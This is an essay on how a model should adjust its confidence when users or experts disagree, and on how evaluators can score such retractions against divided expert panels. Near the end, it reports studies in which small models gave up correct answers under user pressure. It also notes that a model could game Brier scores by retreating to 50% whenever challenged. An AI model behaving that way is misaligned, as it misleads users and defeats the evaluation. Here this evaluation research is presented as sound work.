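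Kelly thinks that person should still give the peer's view some weight. For example, a mathematician might find a valid proof of a famous conjecture and show it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently examines it and declares it unsound. Kelly holds that the mathematician should become less confident, because even someone who has reasoned perfectly can't be certain of having done so.

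The main objection to the total-evidence view is that neither peer can tell which of them read the evidence correctly. Misreading a trial can feel exactly like reading it well, so each will think they are the one entitled to stand firm. Kelly answers that they can feel the same without being equally justified, because a person who recognises what the evidence supports has a better reason for confidence than one who only seems to. This may be true, but it is little help to a model deciding what to do, and graders still have to weigh the disputed trials themselves.

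Christensen answers Kelly's case of the overconfident pair by arguing that moving towards a peer is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, but doesn't repair an earlier mistake. The pair responded properly to each other and still ended up with an unreasonable belief.

One argument some philosophers give for keeping one's view when others disagree is that the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable degree of confidence, so two people can disagree without either having made a mistake. Christensen tests this with two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives diagnosis A a probability of 65%, and the other gives it 35%. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor would be wrong to order it while admitting that the colleague's figure is just as well supported.

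Kelly argued in 2005 that counting experts' opinions along with the trials they read counts the trials twice, but later moved away from this view. The usual reply, given in the encyclopedia's entry, is that when a forensic expert concludes that the evidence points to a defendant's guilt, that conclusion adds to the evidence. The conclusion would add less for someone equally able to read the evidence, but it would still be a check on their own reading.

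So both main views give a model a reason to lower its confidence when competent people disagree, even if those people offer no new argument. The views differ on how much the model should lower it.

### From a count of experts to a probability

Averaging is a poor way to decide how much to change one's confidence. Christensen describes someone who is 92% confident of a claim, after allowing for the chance of a mistake, and who then learns that a peer is 91% confident. Averaging would lower the figure to 91.5%, but the peer's near-agreement should raise it because a mistake is now less likely.

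The result of averaging can also depend on whether peers average before or after seeing new evidence, a problem that *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) identifies in Elga's framework. Suppose two peers are at 70% and 30%, and the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. They end at 67% if they average before seeing it, but at 64% if they average afterward. In *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009), Jehle and Fitelson found that several other obvious ways of turning the view into a formula also fail.

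Bayes' rule avoids these problems, and it also shows that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. Take ten experts, and suppose that each is twice as likely to say the antibiotics help if they do as if they do not, and twice as likely to say they do not help if that is the truth. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. Before hearing from them, a model gives the claim even odds. Six then say that the drugs help and four say that they do not:

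odds = 1 × 2⁶ × (1/2)⁴ = 64/16 = 4

Four of the six supporters cancel out the four dissenters, and the remaining two each double the odds, raising them from even to 4 to 1. That is a probability of 80%, although only 60% of the experts hold the view.

With a hundred such experts, a 60 to 40 split would leave twenty supporters after opposing opinions cancel out, giving odds of more than a million to one. Nobody should be that sure of a claim that forty of those experts reject. The arithmetic is correct, so the assumptions must be wrong, and independence is the first to suspect.

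Kelly warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is. Those who trained at Harvard, where a leading philosopher rejected the distinction, mostly rejected it too. If a student believes something because a teacher does, the student's agreement adds little evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

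Experts can also depend on each other through a shared source. Suppose all ten have formed their view of the antibiotics from one study. If the drugs help, there is a 2/3 chance that the study, read correctly, favours them, and if they do not help, the chance is 1/3. Each expert is twice as likely to endorse the drugs if the study favours them as if it does not. The 6 to 4 split now gives odds of 4 to 1 about what the study shows, and only indirectly about the drugs:

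probability that the drugs help = (0.8 × 2/3) + (0.2 × 1/3) = 0.6

The odds are now 3 to 2, or 60%, instead of 4 to 1. (The match with the share of experts in favour is a coincidence. A 7 to 3 split would give 65%.) Most of the drop occurs because an opinion resting on one weak study is weaker evidence by itself, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The effect of dependence is clearest when the experts agree. Ten unanimous, independent opinions with that ratio would give 90%, but ten readings of one study can never give more than 67%, because that is how probable the claim would be if everyone knew the study favoured it.

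In both calculations, a 5 to 5 split would leave the odds unchanged. Yet Kelly thinks that evenly balanced opinions should still pull people towards agnosticism. A good reason for this is that an even split suggests the question is hard.

Suppose an AI reads trials correctly 90% of the time when they are clear and 50% of the time when they are murky. It can't tell which kind it is reading and gives each a 50% chance, so its confidence should be 70%. It then learns that ten independent experts with the same abilities have split 5 to 5. The chance of that split is about 25% if the trials are murky and 0.15% if they are clear. The trials are therefore almost certainly murky, and the AI's confidence should fall to about 50%, even though nobody has given it an argument.

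### Three challenges from a user

Suppose again that a model has told a parent that the antibiotics help and that the evidence supports 70% confidence in that claim. The parent could challenge this in at least three ways. The figures below are invented and apply only if the model hasn't already taken the experts' opinions into account.

If a parent with no special knowledge says "I disagree," the model has little or no reason to lower its confidence. Christensen thinks a stranger's opinion often deserves some weight, but not when one is much better informed than most people, as a model that has read the trials would be. If parents say this 1.2 times as often about false answers as about true ones, the probability that the answer is true falls from 70% to 66%. If the user is a specialist who says it twice as often about false answers, the probability falls to 54%. A model that can't verify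 the user's expertise should end up somewhere in between.

A parent may tell the model that most specialists disagree, without giving a source. How much this should lower the model's confidence depends on whether the report is true and what it would show if it were. Suppose there is an 80% chance that most specialists would oppose the claim if the drugs did not help, and a 20% chance if they did. Suppose also that parents are 1.5 times as likely to report such a majority when there is one as when there isn't. The parent's remark is then about 1.3 times as likely if the drugs do not help as if they do, and the probability that they help falls to 65%. The model could express slightly less confidence and look for a survey. Withdrawing the answer would treat an unsupported report as if it were a survey.

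A cited survey of experts can justify a much larger change in confidence, depending on how lopsided the result is and how independent the experts are. The table shows the model's new probability that the drugs help, under the same two sets of assumptions about experts as before. The right-hand column assumes that the model's original 70% was not already based on the shared study.

| Experts who say the drugs do not help | Ten independent experts | Ten readings of one study |
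|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 8 of 10 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.2% | 54% |

A full reversal, from "they help" to a confident "they do not", would be an error after either of the first two challenges or after a 6 to 4 survey. Even if the experts were independent, a 6 to 4 split would only make it somewhat more likely that the drugs do not help, and such a close split suggests a hard question, which pulls the probability back towards 50%. An 8 to 2 majority of independent experts could justify a reversal, but even a unanimous survey could not if the experts all relied on one study of this strength.

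The model also needs to check which question the surveyed specialists answered. The encyclopedia's entry distinguishes disagreement about what is true from disagreement about what to do. Doctors could accept that the drugs prevented infections in the RIVUR trial and still think the benefit too small for routine use. So if most specialists in a survey said they would not prescribe the drugs, that would be weak evidence that the drugs do not work.

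### When the model knows better than the experts

A model may have better evidence than the experts, or may have reasoned better from the same evidence. The equal-weight view allows for this. In Elga's full version, you should set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and estimate your chance of being right in a disagreement of this kind. If that chance is 80%, you should be 80% confident that the other person is mistaken.

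A model's record could show that it is better placed than the specialists. If both had answered many similar questions before anyone knew the answers, and the model had been right more often when they disagreed, it would have good reason to give its own answer more weight. Evidence that the experts lacked, such as a large trial published after the survey, could also show that the model is better placed. An evaluator can check the dates without taking a side on the drugs.

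The kind of reasoning also matters. In a variant of the restaurant case, the friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks there is hardly any need to move towards that answer. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has apparently not done it. A model would be in a similar position if it found that the study behind the experts' opinions reported more infections than infected patients. The model could point this out, and the experts' response would be further evidence.

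A model's confidence is much weaker evidence that it knows better. Christensen imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose after unknowingly being given a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. On learning about the drug, the doctor should have someone check the dose, even if it happens to be right. Similarly, if tests show that a model often misreads a certain type of trial, it should be less sure of its reading of the next one, however sound the reasoning looks.

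Even a model with good grounds for trusting itself should take a large, independent majority seriously. Christensen considers an ordinarily accurate calculator who gets one answer while seventeen expert calculators all get another. Keeping full confidence would be grossly irrational, even if the lone answer were correct.

The model can lower its overall confidence and still tell the parent how it reads the trials. It could write that the trials seem to show a small benefit, but most specialists in a recent survey disagreed, so it is unsure. If it gave only a confidence figure that already took the survey into account, a parent who had also seen the survey might treat that figure as one more independent opinion and count the specialists twice.

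## Choosing which experts set the standard

Before a survey of specialists can inform a model, someone has to decide who counts as a specialist. An evaluator who uses expert opinion in place of a missing answer key has to make the same decision. The reference class consists of the experts the evaluator picks and the date of their opinions.

The term comes from an old problem in probability. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people and helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis then has a 10% chance of benefiting if his doctor classes him with the English, and a 90% chance if the doctor classes him with people who have tuberculosis. Records of English people with tuberculosis would be a better guide than either group's records. But the man might also be fifty, a smoker and a clerk,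 and a class defined by everything about him would include only him, so the doctor would have no records to use.

Philosophers usually treated this as a problem for those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions faces some version of it. Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. "The chance that Madeira will help him" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that he is English" or "given that he has tuberculosis", and the figures for these two conditions do not conflict. Hájek concedes that this does not solve the practical problem, since the man still has to decide which figure to act on.

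Both points also apply to retractions. A retraction can be right by the standard of virologists in 2024 and wrong by the standard of the CIA in 2025, without contradiction. To rank or train models, the evaluator still has to pick a standard by specifying the experts' field, their credentials, their country or institution, the date, and the exact wording of the question they answered. Even two options for each would give 32 possible standards.

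### Specialists or the whole field

The question of whether God exists shows how much the choice of field can matter. In 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 people invited completed the PhilPapers survey, a poll of academic philosophers. Of those who answered the question about God, 66.9% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 18.9% towards theism. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who chose one of the two, 78% chose theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

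Suppose a model says that God probably does not exist, the user objects that the specialists disagree, and the model switches to saying that God probably does exist. The switch is an error if philosophers at large set the standard, but a correction if philosophers of religion do.

The blog post *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues for using the specialists because philosophers at large are not the relevant experts on whether God exists. That is plausible, since a philosopher of biology may not have looked at the arguments since university. However, the specialists may have been believers before they studied the arguments, in which case their majority reflects who chose the field more than what they learned there.

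In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked 139 philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. Of these, 43.9% gave upbringing or religious identity as a reason for specialising in it. Only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. Across the whole sample, 13 people had gained religious belief and 17 had lost it.

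If studying the arguments had produced the theist majority, we would expect more specialists to have moved towards theism than away from it. De Cruz's numbers show no sign of that, but they are weak evidence because the respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves. Several had also lost their faith as students, before they specialised, and philosophers who lost it later may have left the field and so missed the survey.

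Specialists also differ from their colleagues on questions that few people grow up caring about. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. In the PhilPapers survey, 23% of decision theorists who picked a side would take only the closed box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. Childhood loyalty can hardly explain that gap, so the gap is better evidence that study changes minds, although people who already favoured taking both boxes may have found decision theory more appealing.

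An evaluator therefore has more reason to defer to decision theorists about Newcomb's problem than to philosophers of religion about God. But the wider profession is not necessarily neutral about God either. Other philosophers' views may also reflect their upbringing, and some may have avoided the philosophy of religion because they had already decided it had no merit.

### Credentials, institutions and stated confidence

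An evaluator who chooses philosophers of religion as the experts still has to decide who qualifies. De Cruz compared four surveys, in which the share of theists ranged from 60.5% to 73.1%. The share was 72.3% in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which drew on the staff of 99 departments and reached only 47 specialists. It was 61.1% in De Cruz's own survey, which included graduate students and recruited through a mailing list and blogs. Some of the difference must be chance in such small samples, but a ten-point difference would be enough to reverse the majority on a more evenly divided question.

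The choice of institutions matters too. To compare 2020 with 2009, the PhilPapers organisers picked 100 departments, most of them highly ranked. In those departments, 12.5% of respondents favoured theism, compared with 18.9% across all departments. The two figures use slightly different counting rules, but this probably explains little of the gap. Country made less difference, as the organisers found only weak links between the region where philosophers worked and what they believed.

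An evaluator can also give some members of a class more weight than others. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls panels of leading economists in the US and Europe, and asks each to rate their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10. According to the Clark Center Forum's *Methodology*, it publishes both unweighted and weighted results. The unweighted result gives every panellist one vote and includes those who don't answer in the total. The weighted result excludes people who don't answer and multiplies each vote by the panellist's confidence. In the Clark Center Forum's *AI and Productivity Growth* poll, the economist Franklin Allen answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 5, so his vote has half the weight of one with a confidence of 10 in the weighted result.

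The two versions can have different winners. On a panel of ten, for example, four members might agree with a statement, each with a confidence of 4, while three disagree, each with a confidence of 9, one is uncertain with a confidence of 5, and two do not reply.

| Answer | Unweighted | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40% | 16/48 = 33% |
| Disagree | 30% | 27/48 = 56% |
| Uncertain | 10% | 5/48 = 10% |
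| No reply | 20% | Left out |

Weighting panellists' answers by their confidence makes sense if the more confident ones know the topic better, as a labour economist might on a question about wages, but it does harm if they are only bolder. An evaluator could test this by checking whether panellists who gave high confidence ratings had been right more often on questions that were later settled. Without that check, the weighted result reflects panellists' temperament as well as their opinions.

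### Dates and wording

On some questions the leading answer changes within a few years. At the departments the PhilPapers organisers used for comparison, 41.0% of philosophers held in 2009 that aesthetic value is objective and 34.5% that it is subjective. By 2020 the figures were 37.8% and 38.1%. A model that switched from the objective view to the subjective one would have moved away from the leading answer in 2009 but towards it in 2020, when the subjective view led by 0.3 percentage points.

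A shift in expert opinion between surveys need not mean that anyone found a better argument. When the organisers compared the answers of people who took part both times, most of the swings were under two points. Much of the change in the profession came from new people joining it. An evaluator who always uses the latest survey may be rewarding models for following generational turnover.

The wording of a question can matter as much as its date. In one poll, the Clark Center asked economists whether using AI over the next ten years would substantially raise income growth in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. In another, the Clark Center Forum asked whether adopting AI would do so within the next ten years. An economist who expects the benefits to arrive slowly could agree with the first statement and reject the second. If a model claims that AI will raise growth "soon"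 and then withdraws the claim, an evaluator could judge the withdrawal against the wrong poll without noticing.

Since September 2022 the Clark Center has tried to limit this problem by using only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to make a difference that matters, and "measurable" means that the direction is clear even if experts might dispute whether the effect is substantial. Even when the terms are defined, answers can depend on which questions came before. The PhilPapers organisers found that the share of philosophers who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five differed by about 12 points, depending on whether they had already answered a question about pushing a man off a footbridge.

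### The origin of COVID-19

The dispute about how the COVID-19 pandemic began involves all of these choices. Most scientists who have taken a position think the virus passed to people from animals, as many earlier viruses did. Others think it escaped during research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors identified the first cases. As of the WHO's 2025 report, nobody had found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak, and China had not released all the records that investigators wanted.

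Between late 2023 and early 2024, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries about the origin of COVID-19. On average, they put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. About a fifth thought an accident was more likely than not. Their answers varied little by region or discipline, so choosing between virologists and epidemiologists matters less here than choosing between scientists and other investigators.

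US intelligence agencies were much more divided. The table gives the positions of nine bodies, including the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments.

| Date | Natural origin more likely | Laboratory or research origin more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| June 2023 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The five bodies that favoured a natural origin in 2021 did so with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and then, in January 2025, the CIA later reached the same conclusion with low confidence. US intelligence agencies use these confidence levels to describe how good the evidence behind a judgment is, not how probable the conclusion is, a distinction also made in the UN's climate assessments. An evaluator who nevertheless counted a moderate-confidence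 judgment twice, as the Clark Center's method might suggest, would reduce the 5 to 3 majority of 2025 to 5 to 4.

Another country's agency can give a very different answer. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%.

In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens published its assessment of how COVID-19 began. The group wrote that the weight of the available evidence suggested a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. It could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested, so it left the question open. One member had resigned, and three others asked the WHO to take their names off the report. An answer key that recorded the group's conclusion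 as a single verdict would leave out this disagreement.

None of these groups is an obvious choice. Each has access to relevant evidence, but, as with the philosophers of religion, there is also reason to question its judgment. Virologists understand the genetic evidence best, but a finding that research caused the pandemic would be bad for their field. Intelligence agencies may have intercepted communications that no scientist has seen, but outsiders can't check that material, and the agencies answer to governments with an interest in the result. The WHO's group drew on scientists from many countries, but it depended on a member state for much of its evidence.

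A grader who enforces the prevailing view may have to stop within months, as Facebook did in the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. On February 8, 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, the company added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it would remove. Eighteen scientists later published a letter in *Science* calling for both natural and laboratory origins to be taken seriously. On May 26, Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing the continuing investigations and the advice of public health experts. President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to look into the question the same day.

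If a model graded under the February rule had said in March that the virus might be man-made, then withdrawn the remark after a user cited the rule, the grader would have marked the retraction as a correction of a falsehood. By June the same grader would have had no basis for that mark, because Facebook had stopped treating the claim as false, though it had not concluded that the claim was true. If the model had instead said that nobody had shown the virus to be man-made, a grader would have had no reason to object under either version of the rule.

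The rule's wording also caused trouble, because "man-made" does not mean the same as "from a laboratory". Researchers can collect a natural virus and then accidentally release it. In 2021 the US agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and most thought, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it. They disagreed mainly about whether a laboratory incident had started the pandemic. A user who cites the CIA's 2025 statement therefore gives a model some reason to take a laboratory accident more seriously, but hardly any reason to agree that the virus was man-made.

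### One retraction under three standards

Suppose a model in July 2025 gives a 90% probability that COVID-19 had a natural origin. The user objects that the CIA now thinks a research-related origin more likely, and the model partly retracts its answer, dropping to 60%. The retraction improves the model's expected Brier score if the probability used as the standard is closer to 60% than to 90%, meaning below 75%. If the standard is above 75%, the retraction worsens the score.

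Judged against the surveyed scientists, the retraction made the model's answer slightly worse, moving it from 13 points above their average of 77% to 17 points below. If that average had been three points lower, the retraction would have counted as a slight improvement.

The intelligence agencies published no probabilities, but their positions limit the average. Suppose the undecided body gives a natural origin a 50% chance and the three that favour a research or laboratory origin give it just under 50%. The average for all nine could reach 75% only if the other five put a natural origin at about 95% or more, which would be odd for bodies with so little confidence in their evidence. By this standard, the retraction almost certainly helps.

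The WHO group's position is too vague to determine a label. The group says the evidence "suggests" a natural origin but considers the question open. That could mean a probability of 65% or 85%, which would lead to opposite labels.

| Reference class | Probability of a natural origin | Moving from 90% to 60% | Moving from 90% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed scientists, 2023–24 | 77% on average | Slightly worse | Better |
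| Nine US intelligence bodies, 2025 | Almost certainly below 75% on average | Better | Better |
| WHO advisory group, 2025 | More likely than not, but open | Unclear | Better, unless the group meant more than 85% |

In the last column, a smaller retraction, from 90% to 80%, scores well under all three standards. By Bayes' rule, dropping to 60% means assuming the CIA's statement was six times as likely if the virus came from research as it was otherwise. Dropping to 80% requires a ratio of only 2.25. The smaller ratio is much more reasonable for a low-confidence judgment that came without new published evidence, so the smaller retraction is also easier to defend. The scores cannot establish this, because they don't account for the user's objection.

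### What an evaluator can do about it

The simplest remedy is to name the reference class before seeing any model's answers. For the COVID-19 question, an evaluator might commit to the average probability that scientists in the 2023–24 survey gave to a natural origin. This prevents anyone from choosing, out of 32 or more possible classes, the one that makes a favoured model look good. However, the evaluator must then keep that class even if it was a bad choice or has gone out of date, as a class named in January 2021 might have by June. The method also needs a survey of the right people on the right question, and most contested questions have none, so somebody would have to pay for one.

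Alternatively, the evaluator can report the score under several classes, as the table above does. Readers can then see whether a result depends on trusting scientists or intelligence agencies, and use the class they find most credible. But a developer who wants to train a model needs one number, or at least a rule for combining several, and choosing that rule again requires deciding which experts to trust. Someone also has to decide which classes belong in the table. Adding a group of committed conspiracy theorists would make almost any result look disputed. Leaving out the intelligence agencies would make the origin of COVID-19 look more settled than it is.

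A stricter approach is to drop any item whose score changes sign from one class of experts to another. The remaining scores have the same sign whichever of those classes is chosen, which makes them attractive for comparing models. However, this removes many of the contested questions the test was meant to cover and keeps those on which the experts nearly agree.

A less obvious problem is that whether an item stays in the test depends on the model's answers as well as on the experts. A model that moved from 90% to 60% on the origin of COVID-19 would have the item dropped, while a model that moved from 90% to 80% could keep it and gain credit. Their scores would then be based on different questions. An evaluator could make the scores comparable by dropping the item for both, but the careful model, which moved to 80%, would lose its credit, the careless one would still avoid a penalty, and the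 test would shrink further with every model added.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference-class problem when someone predicts many individual cases together, though they cannot solve it for any single case. With thousands of patients, for instance, a hospital can compare two rival sets of predictions with what happened to the patients on whom they disagree. An evaluator of contested retractions has no such results to check against. Averaging over a thousand disputed questions would reduce chance errors, but if virologists systematically judged virology too favorably, averaging would not remove that bias.

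Reporting results for several classes of experts loses the least information of these remedies, and naming the classes in advance removes most of the temptation to pick them for their results. An evaluator can do both. For the COVID-19 question, the evaluator would publish the list of classes and the wording before the test, then record the drop to 60% as slightly worse by one standard, better by another and unscored by the third.

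## Scoring a retraction against a divided panel of experts

After choosing a panel, an evaluator still has to turn its members' answers into a score. Suppose six of ten specialists say that long-term antibiotics help children with repeat urinary infections, and four say they don't. A model first gives the claim a probability of 90%, then lowers it to 60% after a parent objects. The retraction looks like a mistake if the evaluator scores both figures against the majority's answer, but not if the evaluator scores them against all ten answers.

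### One label or ten answers

Most tests score the model against the majority vote, so six yes votes and four no votes become a single yes, which counts as 1. Lowering its estimate from 90% to 60% then worsens the model's Brier score, where lower is better, from (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A cruder test that only checks which side of 50% the model is on would give both answers the same score, since 90% and 60% both count as yes.

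Alternatively, the evaluator can score the model against each specialist in turn and take the average:

- At 90%: (0.6 × 0.01) + (0.4 × 0.81) = 0.33
- At 60%: (0.6 × 0.16) + (0.4 × 0.36) = 0.24
- At 10%: (0.6 × 0.81) + (0.4 × 0.01) = 0.49

With this panel, the retraction now improves the score, as would any drop from 90% that stops above 30%. A full reversal to 10% scores worse than staying at 90%, so this method also penalises overreaction.

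If s is the share of experts who say yes and p is the model's probability, the average equals (p − s)² + s(1 − s). The first term is the model's squared distance from the panel. The second depends only on how divided the panel is, and here it is 0.24, so no model can average below that. The second term cancels out when an evaluator compares two answers to the same question, but it makes scores on different questions hard to compare.

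*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses a version without the floor and criticises majority labels for penalising models that express well-founded uncertainty. *The problem with the ‘truth’* proposes labels of this kind for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. If three radiologists read an ultrasound sign differently, the label would record how their opinions were distributed.

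Scoring against all ten answers is also more stable. If two of the six supporters changed their minds, the majority label would change to no, and the same retraction would become a large improvement, from 0.81 to 0.36. Scored against all ten answers, it would be an improvement either way.

### How far to trust the panel's split

Ten specialists are a small sample of a profession. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) applies a simple adjustment to panels of three to six people labelling hate speech. If k of N people vote yes, the adjustment replaces the share k/N with (k + 1)/(N + 2). A unanimous panel of three counts as 80% instead of 100%, and the ten specialists count as 58% instead of 60%.

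The adjustment assumes that, before anyone voted, every share of support in the profession was equally likely. If that is right and the ten specialists are a random sample, there is an 89% chance that fewer than 75% of the profession would say yes. At 75%, the model's two answers would be equally far from the profession's view, and below 75% the revised answer would be closer. So the retraction probably moved the model closer to that view, but a different ten specialists could have suggested otherwise.

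*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for dermatology. Its dataset contains photographs of skin problems with 419 possible diagnoses, and several dermatologists each gave a ranked list of diagnoses for every case. Earlier researchers had combined the lists with a formula and treated the top diagnosis as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate many plausible answer keys, then averaged a classifier's accuracy across them.

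In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Hemangioma ranked first in some versions of the answer key and melanoma in others. One classifier's three suggestions left out melanoma and included the top diagnosis in 70% of versions. Another classifier suggested both and included the top diagnosis in every version. If a chatbot had switched from hemangioma to melanoma, an evaluator with a single key would have scored the switch right or wrong based on a near tie. With many versions, the evaluator could report how often the switch helped.

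The top diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. One classifier's overall accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of the answer key, enough to change which of two similar systems scores higher.

Stutz and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the disagreement. Dermatologists can make mistakes, which a larger or better-trained panel would reduce. A photograph can also contain too little information to settle the diagnosis, in which case adding dermatologists doesn't help. A model should usually keep a well-supported answer if the dissenters are mistaken, but lower its confidence if the photograph is ambiguous. The method can't reliably separate the two cases because it uses only the dermatologists' answers. The evaluator also has to decide how much to trust the dermatologists, and accuracy changed with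 that choice.

### Why a divided panel is a weak test

Even with a fair sample, a closely divided panel says little about which models are good. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this with a coin toss. Suppose a test treats the majority's answer as correct, and another equally qualified expert takes it. If 60% of experts chose the majority's answer, Elangovan and colleagues assume that the newcomer will also choose it with a probability of 60%, like a biased coin landing heads. They also assume that answers to different questions are independent. It follows that:

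expected accuracy = rate of agreement with the majority

On 100 questions with 6 to 4 splits, the newcomer would average 60 correct answers and have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80. On 100 questions with 9 to 1 splits, the newcomer would average 90 and have a 99% chance of reaching 80. Someone tossing a fair coin would average 50 on either test, so an expert would beat a guesser by an average of 40 points when the panel mostly agrees, but by only 10 when it is divided.

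This figure is what a typical expert should score, but a model can score higher. A model that always predicted the majority's answer would score 100% on questions where individual experts averaged 60%, and it could do so without knowing more medicine than the experts.

Elangovan and colleagues checked the coin-toss model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. Five radiologists had judged each X-ray for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and the majority judgment on each finding served as the answer key. The researchers compared this key with the answers of three other radiologists and four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Using separate radiologists matters because someone who helped form the majority would be more likely to agree with it.

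When all five reference radiologists agreed, the other three matched the key 95% of the time on average. When the five split 3 to 2, the three matched it 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%. The AI models' weaknesses were also much easier to see on the unanimous cases. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, the radiologists scored 98% on those cases, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 both scored 72%. On the 3 to 2 cases, the radiologists scored 67% and the two models 60% and 62%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 3 on the divided cases but worse when the radiologists agreed.

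Elangovan and colleagues advise evaluators to report results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases at each level and the number of experts per case. They also warn against drawing conclusions about a model from an overall score below 80% on yes-or-no questions.

They argue that scoring against the full split does not avoid the problem. A model that answers 50% to everything always has a Brier score of 0.25. When the ten specialists split 6 to 4, the best possible score is 0.24, so a model that knows nothing does only 0.01 worse. A model could drop to 50% whenever a user objected and still get nearly the best possible score on the most divided questions. The table shows how the average score depends on the level of agreement.

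| Experts who say yes | Model stays at 90% | Drops to 60% | Drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions at each of the six levels. A model that always stays at 90% and a model that always drops to 60% would both average 0.21. Reporting scores by level shows that the first model is overconfident when experts are split, and that the second gives up answers that every expert accepts.

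### Expert confidence as the answer key

Some panels publish a joint statement of their confidence instead of individual votes. The US National Climate Assessment attaches one of four confidence labels to its findings. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) used these labels in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* to test how models respond when a user disagrees.

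The dataset contains 770 claims from the fourth and fifth assessments. The experts who wrote the assessments had very high confidence in 22.3% of the claims, high confidence in 53.9%, medium in 22.1% and low in 1.7%. Nineteen models had to choose the confidence level the experts had assigned to each claim. The models were small, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, so leading systems may behave differently.

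The sixteen conditions combined four amounts of evidence with four kinds of user. The model saw the claim alone, the claim and the assessment's summary of the evidence, those two and the assessment's list of research gaps, or all of these and the assessment's explanation of its confidence level. The user was neutral, asserted a wrong label, questioned the right one, or reported that researchers disagreed with the right one. When the user argued for a label, it was at the far end of the scale, such as "low" for a claim the assessment rated as high confidence. Each run was a single message, so the effect of pressure is a difference between separate runs, and no model retracted an answer it had already given.

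Because the labels have an order, mistaking "high" for "medium" should cost less than mistaking it for "low". The ordinary Brier score treats the two errors alike. Koneru and colleagues therefore used the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that checks the model at each of the three dividing lines between labels:

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)²

F₁ is the probability the model gives to the first label, F₂ to the first two together, and F₃ to the first three. Each O is 1 if the correct label is in the corresponding group and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose the correct label is "high", the second of the four. A model that is certain of "medium" is wrong at one dividing line and scores 1, while a model that is certain of "low" is wrong at two and scores 2. A model that puts 70% on "high" and 30% on "medium" scores 0.09, so a small loss of confidence can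 produce a small change in the score.

User pressure had large effects. Given only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the right label 52.9% of the time when the user was neutral and 4.3% when the user said that some researchers disagreed. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% when told of the disagreement, but to 14.7% when the user just questioned the rating. Larger models within a family did not always resist pressure better than smaller ones.

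Even without pressure, neither Mistral-7B nor Qwen2.5-7B did better than a model that always answered "high", which would be right 53.9% of the time. Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% both with a neutral user and with reported dissent. It probably answered "high" to almost every question. If so, its unchanged score is not evidence of good judgment.

More evidence helped some models resist the reported dissent. Given all of it, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.6% and 56.5%. But the full text included the assessment's own description of its confidence, in the same standard terms as the labels. A model could often find the answer by reading it, which makes the remaining errors more striking.

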